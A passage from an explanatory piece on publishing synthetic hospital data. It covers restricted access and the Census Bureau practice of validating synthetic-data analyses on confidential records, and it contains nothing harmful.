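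| A leak could cause serious harm, and the publisher can neither test the data properly nor control access | Withhold the data |

Restricted access lets the hospital check who receives the data, forbid attacks by contract and stop supplying the data if a better attack appears. It doesn't make the records safer, so a dataset that failed the test still needs fixing before release.

Researchers may not need very accurate synthetic data if someone can run their final analysis on the real records. Opoku and Banahene describe how the US Census Bureau does this with a synthetic version of one of its surveys. Users write and test their programs on the synthetic data, then ask Census staff to run them on the confidential data and review the output before releasing it. With the same arrangement, the hospital could publish a cruder dataset with a small ε, since researchers' final results would not depend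 on the synthetic records.
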